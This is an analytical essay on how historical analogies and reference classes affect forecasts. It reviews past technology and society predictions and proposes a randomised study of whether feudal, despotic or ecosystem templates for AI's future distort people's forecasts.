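Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team in Israel designing a school course on decision making. He asked the members how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a member with a lot of experience of new courses to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and this project ended up taking eight.

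Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that people tend to treat their own problem as unique and neglect past statistics. People who take this *inside view* base a prediction on a plan or scenario. The *outside view* starts from how a reference class of similar cases turned out, including the failures. By these definitions, someone who relies on a single historical analogy may still be taking the inside view.

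Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested analogies on private-equity investments, which are stakes in companies not traded on a stock exchange. Using a reference class produced better decisions than using a few analogies that the decision maker already knew. In a similar exercise described by McKinsey Quarterly, a private-equity group first forecast an investment's return step by step from its own plan, and the median forecast was about 50%. The group then had to compare the investment with categories of similar ones. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* gives a second-hand account, drawn from a popular book, of investors who predicted returns 50% higher on their own deals than on closely similar outside deals. The account illustrates an error that people can find before the outcome is known, because a forecaster needs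 a reason to expect such different returns from such similar deals.

Lovallo and colleagues' second test concerned film revenues. They found that *similarity-based forecasting*, which combines a reference class with judgements of how similar each case is, beat regression models. A simple way to combine the two is a weighted average:

forecast = (*s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

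Here *y* is the outcome of each past case and *s* is its similarity to the target. In an invented example, three earlier films earned $40 million, $100 million and $200 million, and have similarity ratings of 5, 3 and 2. The forecast is (200 + 300 + 400)/10 = $90 million. Using only the closest film would give $40 million, and ignoring similarity would give about $113 million. Films the forecaster rates as less similar still count, which limits the error if the closest match is misleading.

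Green and Armstrong's results seem to conflict with this. They tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies that experts had rated, and the forecasts were right 39% or 40% of the time, less often than when they used only each expert's closest analogy. One possible reason is that recalled cases aren't a proper reference class, since people remember some more easily than others. Adding more of them may repeat a bias instead of correcting it. Another possible reason is that film revenues can be averaged, but takeover outcomes such as a partial sale and a failed takeover can't.

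Choosing a reference class also involves judgement. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) discuss the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time of the invasion in 2003, eight of 194 countries (about 4%) had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 26 countries (13%). Three of 18 Middle Eastern countries (17%) had such weapons. Any of these base rates should have made analysts hesitate to express near certainty, although evidence specific to Iraq could have justified a higher estimate.

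The three percentages at least lead to similar advice, but for a target unlike anything before it, different reference classes could support opposite conclusions. *The Outside View's Domain*, a forum post, mocks careless use of the method with a dialogue in which Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. When the other speaker objects that these are different things, Plato replies that research has shown that the outside view predicts better. The weakness behind the joke is real, because tests on school courses and films can't show which cases belong in the same class as advanced AI.

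### Training in forecasting tournaments

Chang and colleagues also provide the best randomised evidence on whether people can learn to forecast more accurately. From 2011 to 2015, their Good Judgment Project competed in forecasting tournaments run for American intelligence agencies. Each year participants could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned participants to either no training or a course that took less than an hour. The course taught them to use reference classes (which it called comparison classes), average independent estimates and watch for common biases, among other principles.

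Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years, by between 6% and 12%. In the first year, they averaged 0.38, compared with 0.42 for untrained forecasters. The tournament used the original Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would have scored 0.5. The analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions, which could have biased the comparison if training affected who kept going.

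These gains may not have come from learning about comparison classes. In the first year, another group took a course on scenarios that taught them to question assumptions, identify causes and consider best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, compared with 10% for those who learned about comparison classes and other principles of probability. So thinking through stories can accompany better forecasts, at least when people learn to consider several and challenge each one.

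The evidence for comparison classes in particular comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts made using comparison classes had an adjusted average score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with a box ticked (lower is better). Of the ten principles, using comparison classes was the only one with a significant link to greater accuracy.

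Nobody randomly assigned forecasters to tick that box, so the comparison classes may not have caused the good scores. Better forecasters may like comparison classes, or people may use them mainly when good records exist. The same caution applies to forecasts marked "post-mortem analysis", which had much worse scores than average. Chang and colleagues think this is because people usually carry out post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong. If so, reviewing mistakes didn't necessarily make anyone less accurate.

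### What carries over to forecasts of AI's social form

Forecasters can easily adopt some of these habits. They can list several cases before judging any of them, write down the differences as well as the similarities, and choose a rule for combining the cases before they see which forecast it will give. These habits don't require the future to resemble the past closely. That they would make forecasts about AI more accurate is an inference, because every test used questions that resolved within months or years, with fixed outcomes and usually plenty of past cases.

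For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers drew up the fixed list of possible outcomes after the conflict was over, so they could make sure it included roughly what had happened. Nobody can do this for society in 2050. If the true outcome is missing from the list, structured analogies will produce a wrong forecast however carefully the experts rate their cases. The method therefore doesn't protect against the most worrying effect of a template, which is to stop people considering the future that arrives.

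Matching outcomes would also be harder. A takeover bid succeeds or fails, but an expert who listed medieval England as an analogy would have to decide what its outcome was. Lords dominated the countryside in 1300, which supports a forecast of lasting dependence, but serfdom had largely disappeared by about 1500, which supports a forecast that dependence will fade. Having to choose an outcome might still be useful, because people who call the future feudal seldom say which part of feudalism's history they expect to repeat.

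People forecasting the society AI will bring would have no direct experience to draw on. In Green and Armstrong's study, experts' forecasts were right 49% of the time when the analogy came from their own life or that of someone close, and 37% when it came from other people's accounts, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance even in a one-tailed test. No one alive has lived under medieval feudalism or in a fictional world like that of *The Matrix*. Some people have lived under dictatorships, but none of those dictatorships could replace its soldiers with machines.

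The three templates also differ in how easily forecasters could use them as reference classes. The 280 autocratic regimes that Geddes and her co-authors counted offer a starting point for forecasts about human dictators, though AI might change the odds. For feudalism, historians would first have to agree on which societies to count. For an ecosystem of AI agents, a forecaster could use markets, animal populations or computer networks, but has no tournament results to help choose among them.

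Language models might ease one difficulty, because they could list far more cases than an expert remembers. But a model's training data may include how most past conflicts ended, so a fair test of its forecasts would need questions that nobody could answer when its training finished. Even a perfect record on such questions would show only that the model could forecast events that resolve soon enough to check.

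## The record of earlier public forecasts about technology and society

Forecasts from decades ago have had time to succeed or fail. Since the 1960s people have predicted what computers would do to society, often by comparing the change to an earlier upheaval. Many of these predictions were wrong. The comparisons may be partly to blame, but forecasters also go wrong by extending a short trend, misreading the economy, or assuming that people will want whatever engineers can build.

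### Automation and the end of jobs, 1964

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about upheavals in weapons, human rights and production. Most of the memorandum concerned "cybernation", the committee's word for combining computers with machines that regulate themselves.

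The committee compared cybernation to the rise of farming and the rise of industry. Farming took centuries to replace hunting and gathering, and industry spread in under 200 years. The committee expected cybernation to spread faster still, and to differ from industry as much as industry had differed from farming. It drew from the comparison the idea that a new way of producing things overturns the old way of sharing them out. It therefore concluded that the link between jobs and incomes "is being broken" and proposed giving everyone an adequate income as a right.

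It also made testable forecasts: private companies would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years, unemployment among Black Americans would not fall substantially, and a permanent jobless class would form. As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962.

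Unemployment then fell to 3.5% by 1969, and private employers added more than nine million jobs. The rate for non-white workers dropped from 9.6% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, though it remained about twice the rate for white workers. Free Systems' *THE CYBERNATION REVOLUTION*, a newsletter article comparing the memorandum to today's AI debate, calls the experts "SUPER wrong" but adds that this time could be different. The committee deserves credit for noticing that some people had stopped looking for work, because the share of American men aged 25 to 54 in the labour force has fallen considerably since then.

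A forecaster without the analogy could have started with a longer trend. In *Statues of Daedalus* (1965), Michael Harrington, who signed the memorandum, reported that output per hour grew by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.6% from 1960 to 1963. He took the difference as a sign of automation. But three years are a small sample, and these three included the recovery from a recession, when output per hour usually rises quickly.

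The forecaster could also have taken the rival explanation more seriously. Most economists thought that unemployment was high because people and governments were spending too little. The memorandum describes this view and rejects it. The disagreement comes down to simple arithmetic:

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

Output per worker was rising by about 3.5% a year and the labour force by about 1.5%, so national output had to grow by about 5% a year to keep unemployment steady. The committee likewise calculated that output had to rise by $30 billion a year, or about 5% of the roughly $600 billion total. It expected such growth to become harder to achieve. Instead, output grew by about 6% a year from 1964 to 1966, helped by a tax cut that Johnson had signed a month before the memorandum and later by spending on the Vietnam War.

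The analogy probably wasn't the main cause of the error, since the short trend and the dismissal of weak demand would have led to much the same forecast without it. If anything, the committee drew too little from the analogy. Most people who left farming eventually found other work, so someone who asked how earlier revolutions turned out would have expected new jobs. The committee took only the idea that each revolution makes the old rules obsolete, which may have made it easier to set aside fifty years of data. That is an inference, because the memorandum doesn't record how its members reached their conclusions.

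### The independence of cyberspace, 1996

The analogy mattered more in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). John Perry Barlow, a former cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. He wrote the declaration when President Clinton signed a telecommunications law restricting indecent speech on the internet.

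In the accompanying email, Barlow said it was a good time to "dump some tea in the virtual harbor", as American colonists had done in Boston in 1773. He argued that governments need the consent of the governed and had never asked internet users for it, and he compared those users to colonists under "distant, uninformed powers". He also compared cyberspace to the frontier, describing it as new country where the young were natives and their parents would always be immigrants, and his email signature gave the address of his "Home(stead) Page".

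Barlow named seven countries, including China, Germany and the United States, that were putting up "guard posts" on the internet. He predicted that these might work briefly but would fail once digital media were everywhere. He also expected users to govern themselves through ethics and enlightened self-interest, without physical force.

The government controls that Barlow expected to fail have lasted. China built a filtering system that still blocks many foreign sites. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching its auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and in 2011 Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access for several days. American internet users escaped the rules that had angered Barlow only because the US Supreme Court struck them down as unconstitutional in 1997. His own foundation was one of the plaintiffs and relied on the courts of a government whose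 authority he had rejected.

Some of the declaration has aged better. Volunteers write and enforce most of Wikipedia's rules, for example. Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) reports that Barlow still stood by his argument, and suggests his strongest example may be the fight over copyright. Courts shut down the music-sharing service Napster in 2001, but people kept copying music in other ways. Quartz both praised and criticized the declaration in the title of its article *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* (2016).

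A forecaster in 1996 could have done better by ignoring the American Revolution and asking where the users, cables and computers were. All of them were within the jurisdiction of some country's police. In December 1995, after an investigation by prosecutors in Munich, the online service CompuServe blocked about 200 discussion groups for its subscribers around the world. Barlow conceded the essential point when he wrote that users would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies", because a government that can fine or arrest people can usually influence what they do online.

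The American colonists had an army, a French alliance and an ocean between them and London. In Gentner's terms, the internet users Barlow spoke for shared the colonists' grievance and language, but not the causes of their success. The frontier was also a doubtful precedent, because American settlers depended on the federal government for soldiers, land titles and subsidised railways, and the government extended its laws to them.

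Barlow's template also mostly left out companies. He described the "information industries" as increasingly obsolete and directed most of his anger at governments, yet a few companies now write the rules for much of what people say online. Drahos, who had warned of "information feudalism" a year earlier, expected private power to grow. Working from similar evidence, Drahos compared the situation to feudalism and noticed a danger that Barlow, who was thinking of colonists, mostly missed. However, Drahos may have chosen feudalism because he was already worried about private power.

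### Vietnam and the private use of analogies

Public documents can't establish whether an analogy led to a conclusion or was only used to present it. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tried to answer this question in *Analogies at War* (1992), which examines how American officials decided to send ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. Although the decision wasn't about technology, the officials left records of their private discussions.

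Khong argued that analogies help decision makers define a problem, judge the stakes and find a solution. They also help people judge whether each option will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. The judgments about success and danger are forecasts.

Officials used Munich to judge what was at stake in Vietnam, and concluded that giving in to an aggressor would lead to a larger war. They took a more detailed plan from Korea. In 1950 an American-led force saved South Korea from an invasion by the North, but when it advanced towards the Chinese border, China entered the war. Officials who reasoned from Korea expected that American troops could save South Vietnam too, provided they did not provoke China.

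George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred a comparison with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. He predicted that the United States would also become stuck in a war it couldn't win. His colleagues replied that the United States was far stronger than France and wasn't fighting for a colony.

The Rockefeller Foundation essay presents Korea as the argument against intervening in Vietnam, but Khong considered it the most influential argument for intervening. He thought the Korean analogy also explained the form of the intervention. Johnson rejected both withdrawal and the most aggressive proposals, and sent troops in stages. The Munich analogy supports any firm response, so it can't explain why he chose that one, whereas the Korean analogy supports intervening without drawing China in.

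Khong had other reasons for thinking that the analogies shaped the decision. Officials relied on them in private meetings and memos, where they had no public to win over, and he interviewed several of the surviving participants. Officials also kept using the Korean analogy when Ball attacked it. In October 1964 Ball had listed the differences in detail: South Korea had a stable government, the United Nations had backed its defence, and the North had openly invaded, whereas South Vietnam faced an insurgency. Neustadt and May later recommended this kind of comparison in *Thinking in Time*, which the Rockefeller Foundation essay cites, but Ball's experience suggests that it may not be enough to change minds.

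This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the 1964 memorandum or Barlow's declaration, and it fits the laboratory finding that reminders of Munich can affect students who don't notice them. But officials also have to persuade each other in private, so an analogy they use there can still serve to justify a choice rather than shape it. Nearly all of them wanted to contain communism, and many feared the political damage of losing South Vietnam. These motives might have led to the same choice without the Korean analogy. The episode also doesn't count against analogies in general, since Ball based the most accurate forecast on one.

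### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Single cases can show how a forecast went wrong, but measuring how often forecasts go wrong requires a larger set. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate). About 45% of the forecasts received an average grade of 2 or better, which the paper counted as accurate.

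Forecasts about computers and communication did especially well. The experts gave some of their best grades to forecasts of widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also gave 25 "less likely" innovations odds of anywhere from 1 to 5 against to 5 to 1 in favour, and 5 to 1 is a probability of 83%, so the main hundred should have been likelier than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was

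0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45

They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser admits that their wording is somewhat ambiguous, and that nobody knows how other experts in 1967 would have rated the same list.

Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, blames the errors in earlier forecasts on extrapolation, and they don't seem to come from historical analogies. Someone in 1966 who extended the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected much more than happened, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics. Kay also points out that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people didn't want them. Misjudging what people want ought to matter more for social forecasts, which depend on what people choose to do with a technology as well as on whether it works.

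*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all. Forecasters who expected things to stay the same did no better than those who expected change.

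### Grading Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

For a project that Holden Karnofsky commissioned, the research group Arb collected 475 files of non-fiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, about a third of their total. These writers were famous for their stories, so choosing them avoided the bias of picking people famous for being right. Graders gave each prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested.

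Arb sorted the predictions by whether they concerned technology alone, its interaction with the economy, or its interaction with culture. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports the totals for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, leaving out ambiguous cases. Subtracting the purely technical predictions from these totals gives a rough score for the social ones.

| Writer | All predictions right | Technology alone | Economy and culture |
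|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did worse on economy and culture, which agrees with Wise's finding. The size of the gap is less certain, because the categories are loose and the predictions aren't independent. In Arb's file for Clarke, a forecast that computers would eliminate some clerical jobs counts as purely technical. One sentence about the jobs robots would do by 2019 became at least five entries, four of which the graders marked correct. The "culture" category includes minor matters such as how students hand in their essays, and few of its predictions concern who will hold power.

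Karnofsky finds the overall record "fine". He is impressed that Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, such as his 1964 forecast that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones. Heinlein got only one of 17 right. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". But a hit rate means little without knowing how many correct predictions to expect by chance. Difficulty ratings only partly make up for this, because the raters already know the outcomes.

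The software engineer Dan Luu found much lower accuracy in a different group. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were specific enough. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. The choice of people and the strictness of the grading may explain much of the difference from Arb's results. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu got 7% by grading a list of predictions that one of them had cited. Karnofsky summarises other assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, which found that those about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, and those about 2019 were wrong nearly three times as often as right.

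Luu traced the failures to people who applied one big idea to everything, assumed that exponential growth would continue, treated a technology as a cure for every problem, or knew their subjects only superficially. Dixon, for instance, correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper but concluded that households would have many of them, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread. The more accurate forecasters Luu discusses, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, understood their industry in detail. But he chose them from memory, so they are weaker evidence than the failures.

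Luu does not list misleading analogies among the common errors, but they may still have contributed, because an analogy can be the big idea that someone applies to everything. None of these projects seems to have recorded which predictions rested on an analogy, so nobody can use them to compare forecasts made with analogies to forecasts made without.

### Famous failures and heeded warnings

The memorandum and Barlow's declaration are well known partly because they now look wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often such forecasts fail. People tend to remember forecasts of underwater cities and forget those that predicted too little change. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites mobile phones and computers as technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters.

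Vague wording makes forecasts hard to grade even in a systematic sample. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade ten of Asimov's predictions with Arb's point system, and its scores matched those of Arb's graders on seven. Social predictions are probably harder to grade than Asimov's, since there is no agreed threshold for "a permanent jobless class". Graders also have to decide how to score a forecast that comes true late. Clarke wrote in 1986 that computers would learn to program computers and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb assigned this a target date of 2019 and marked it wrong, and under those rules it stays wrong however much code AI writes now.

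A successful warning can look like a failed forecast. Before 2000, engineers warned that software which stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs, and little went wrong. If *q* is the chance of a disaster when nobody acts, *h* the chance that people heed the warning, and *e* the chance that their action works, the chance of disaster after the warning is

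*q*(1 − *he*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody acts, a public warning has a 50% chance of being heeded, and action has a 75% chance of preventing the disaster. The chance of disaster after a warning is then 50%. If no disaster happens, a forecaster who said 80% gets a bad Brier score of 0.64, even if 80% was exactly right for a world that did nothing.

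This excuse is weak in the case of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution. In its 1964 covering letter, the committee predicted unprecedented economic and social disorder unless the government adopted policies like the ones it proposed, and said that milder measures such as Johnson's War on Poverty seemed bound to fall short. Congress never created a guaranteed income, and employment rose anyway. Riots broke out in Los Angeles in 1965 and Detroit in 1967, but national unemployment was falling at the time, so mass joblessness from automation is a poor explanation for them.

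Barlow, by contrast, was trying to make his forecast come true. He hoped his words would spread until they became "a great shout", so it may be unfair to grade him as though he were only predicting. In a passage from *The Population Bomb* (1968) that Luu quotes, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famine on that scale didn't come, and Ehrlich couldn't claim that his warning had prevented it, because he had said that no programme could.

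## How to test whether these analogies mislead

We can't tell from old forecasts what Barlow would have predicted if he had never thought of the American colonists. For AI, a randomised experiment could compare forecasts made with and without the analogies. Researchers would give people different texts about the future of AI, ask them how likely certain events are by set dates, and score the answers as those dates passed. The study could settle whether the three analogies change forecasts of the next few years, but it would be harder to settle whether they make those forecasts worse.

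### Five texts with the same facts

The study needs five groups. Three would each read a text with one analogy (feudal, despotic or ecosystem), a fourth would read a text with all three, and a fifth would read a text with none. Every text would be the same length and contain the same dozen facts, such as who owns AI chips, what police forces buy, and what AI agents can trade. Of the single-analogy texts, only the feudal one would describe the chip owners as lords. The no-analogy text would fill the spare space with neutral material, such as how engineers cool data centres.

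*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports an experiment with a good control group. Some participants used an AI tool to write a personal story about a medical appointment delayed by cuts to research training. The control group used the same tool to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours, so they did the same kind of task without the political content.

Keeping the facts equal matters because new information in a text can also change readers' views. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. But the positive and negative messages made different claims, so the study can't show whether an analogy changes minds when the claims stay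 the same.

Giving each group the same facts also makes the test a little artificial. Varoufakis and Kotkin choose facts that suit their comparison, and some of their essays' influence may come from that choice. Two extra groups could read a one-sided argument about concentrated ownership, one with the comparison to feudal lords and one without it. These groups would also show whether the survey can detect any change, which is why Hou and colleagues included their articles on AI's dangers.

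Participants would give probabilities before and after reading. Half would first complete the sentence "AI is like…", as in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, who argue that metaphors can reveal perceptions people struggle to put into words. Someone who already compares AI to an overlord may react differently to the despotic text. Only half should get this question, because it might itself bring an analogy to mind.

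Excluding people who fail a comprehension check can make the groups in an experiment less comparable. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine questions correctly, which removed 19% of the people who read the plain articles about language models and 12.5% of those who read the human-like version. If careless readers are more likely to fail the check on a harder text, the remaining groups will differ in how carefully they read, even though people were assigned at random.

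*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) handled this better by letting people reread the text until they answered correctly. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised support for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Yet people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job to technology within five years did not differ significantly between groups. A study that large should usually detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

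Here too, a text changed what people wanted without clearly changing what they expected, so the new study has to ask for forecasts directly. It should also ask again after a delay, because Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect on policy preferences when they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

### Events on which the templates disagree

Each event needs a deadline, a data source everyone can check, and a threshold that people with different templates would disagree about. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025. At that pace of eight points in seven quarters, they would own about 80% by the end of 2027, so researchers could ask whether their share will exceed 80% by then. Asking whether it will exceed 50% would be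 useless, because nearly everyone would say yes.

The question would have to allow for gaps in the data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of computing power to "Other" customers. Owning chips also differs from using them, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* launched separate estimates of how much computing power the leading developers use, whoever owns it. Someone forecasting from the feudal analogy would have to say whether the lord is the company that owns the chips or the company that rents chips from others to run a popular model.

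Evidence on switching is less direct. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that many apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, use several models at once, but OpenRouter probably attracts customers who find switching easy. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added data from Microsoft's cloud service and found that more firms had begun to use several models, though most still concentrated on one. Researchers can't tell from usage records whether a firm stays with one model because it likes it or because switching is too hard. They would have to survey firms about how much money and staff time switching would take.

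For checks on rulers, the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) publishes yearly expert ratings of how far legislatures and courts constrain the executive in most countries. The table lists possible indicators for each template and the direction in which the template's supporters might expect each one to move.

| Indicator | Feudal | Despotic | Ecosystem | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching AI supplier | Rises | No clear prediction | Stays low | New survey of firms; usage data from Demirer and colleagues as a rough guide |
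| Computing power held by the five largest owners | Share rises | Share falls if states build their own | Share falls | Epoch AI |
| Commission that AI platforms charge sellers | Rises | No clear prediction | Falls | Companies' published fees |
| Checks on executives | No clear prediction | Weaken | Little change | V-Dem |
| Police and soldiers per dollar of security spending | Little change | Fall | Little change | Government budgets, often incomplete in autocracies |
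| Transactions between AI agents | Share grows, mostly inside a few platforms | Share stays small, or grows under state control | Share grows across many platforms | Payment companies' records, if researchers can obtain them |
| Model use going to the three largest developers | Share rises | No clear prediction | Share falls | OpenRouter, for its own customers only |

These directions are inferences from the arguments for each template, and supporters might reject some of them. Dean and Varoufakis would probably disagree about several. Researchers should therefore ask supporters of each template to fill in the table before the study starts, so that nobody can reinterpret the predictions later. Researchers can also use the gaps in the table. A despotic forecast gives little guidance about commissions or switching, so those events can test whether the despotic text changes forecasts that it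 gives readers little reason to change.

### How many people

To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the study needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²

people in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. If *d* is 0.2, then *n* = 2 × 7.84/0.04 = 392, or 1,960 people for five groups.

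A fifth of a standard deviation is a small shift. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports standard deviations of about 25 to 29 points for answers from AI researchers and the public on a scale from 0 to 100. If forecasts in the new study varied as much, the shift would be five or six percentage points. Detecting a shift half that size would take four times as many people.

Comparing four texts with the no-analogy text also creates four chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by four corrects for this, but raises the required sample to about 558 people per group. Adjusting for the forecasts people made before reading would reduce that number to about 357 if those forecasts correlate at 0.6 with the later ones. Online survey companies can easily recruit that many.

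### Why events are scarcer than people

Suppose the feudal group gives an event an 80% chance, the no-analogy group gives it 55%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.80² = 0.64 and 0.55² = 0.30, so the feudal text appears to have made the forecasts much worse. But if 55% was exactly right, there was a 55% chance that the event would happen and the feudal group would score better, with 0.04 against 0.20, even though the no-analogy group had the correct probability.

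MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how long luck takes to even out. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, and they answer *N* independent questions, the gap between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√*N*. If one of them gives exactly the right probabilities, the expected gap is δ². That gap reaches two standard deviations, about the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation, when

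δ² = 2δ/√*N*, or *N* = 4/δ²

For the groups at 80% and 55%, δ is 0.25 and *N* is 64. For a difference of 5.5 points, which is roughly what 392 people per group can detect, *N* is about 1,300. MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting contest for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

Recruiting more people can't solve this, since ten thousand people who forecast the same event still have only one outcome between them. Adding related events helps less than it seems to. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then *N* questions carry about as much information as

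*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, 64 questions are worth fewer than five, and even a million would be worth no more than five. AI forecasts are especially exposed to this, because a slump in AI investment could change chip ownership, commissions and trade between agents all at once. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, acknowledges that its own tests assume independent questions and may overstate confidence if that is wrong.

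Researchers can spread their questions across countries, industries and years, and avoid asking about the same trend several times. Even then, they would probably have good evidence about whether analogies influence forecasts, but weak evidence about whether they make forecasts more or less accurate.

### Signs that appear before events resolve

Some distortions can be detected from the forecasts alone, before the outcome is known. Researchers could define feudal, despotic, ecosystem and "something else" futures so that exactly one must come true, then ask people for the probability of each separately. The four probabilities should add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists more tests of this kind. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and if one event implies another, the first can't be more probable than the second.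 These checks were designed for AI systems, but they apply equally to people.

The feudal text's readers giving totals further from 1 than the no-analogy group would count against the text. A total above 1 isn't enough by itself, because people's probabilities often fail to add up to 1 even without an analogy. Totals can also fall below 1. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* cites an earlier study in which people's probabilities for two opposite outcomes added up to about 0.92 on average.

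Incoherence is also only a rough sign of inaccuracy. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, found that people whose judgements about poker hands were more coherent also tended to be more accurate, though some earlier studies had found no such link. Correcting the numbers mechanically can make them less accurate, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) point out for AI forecasters in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. If someone gives an event 90% and its opposite 30%, scaling these to add up to 100% gives 75% and 25%. If the true chance was 90%, the first answer was right before the correction and is 15 points too low after it.

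The spread of answers is more conclusive. For any event, whatever happens,

average of individual Brier scores = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

If the feudal and no-analogy groups have the same average forecast, but the feudal readers' forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.25, their individual scores will be worse by 0.09 − 0.0625 = 0.0275 on average. Researchers could calculate this difference on the day of the survey. An analogy that pushes people toward opposite extremes therefore makes them less accurate as individuals, even if the group's average forecast doesn't change.

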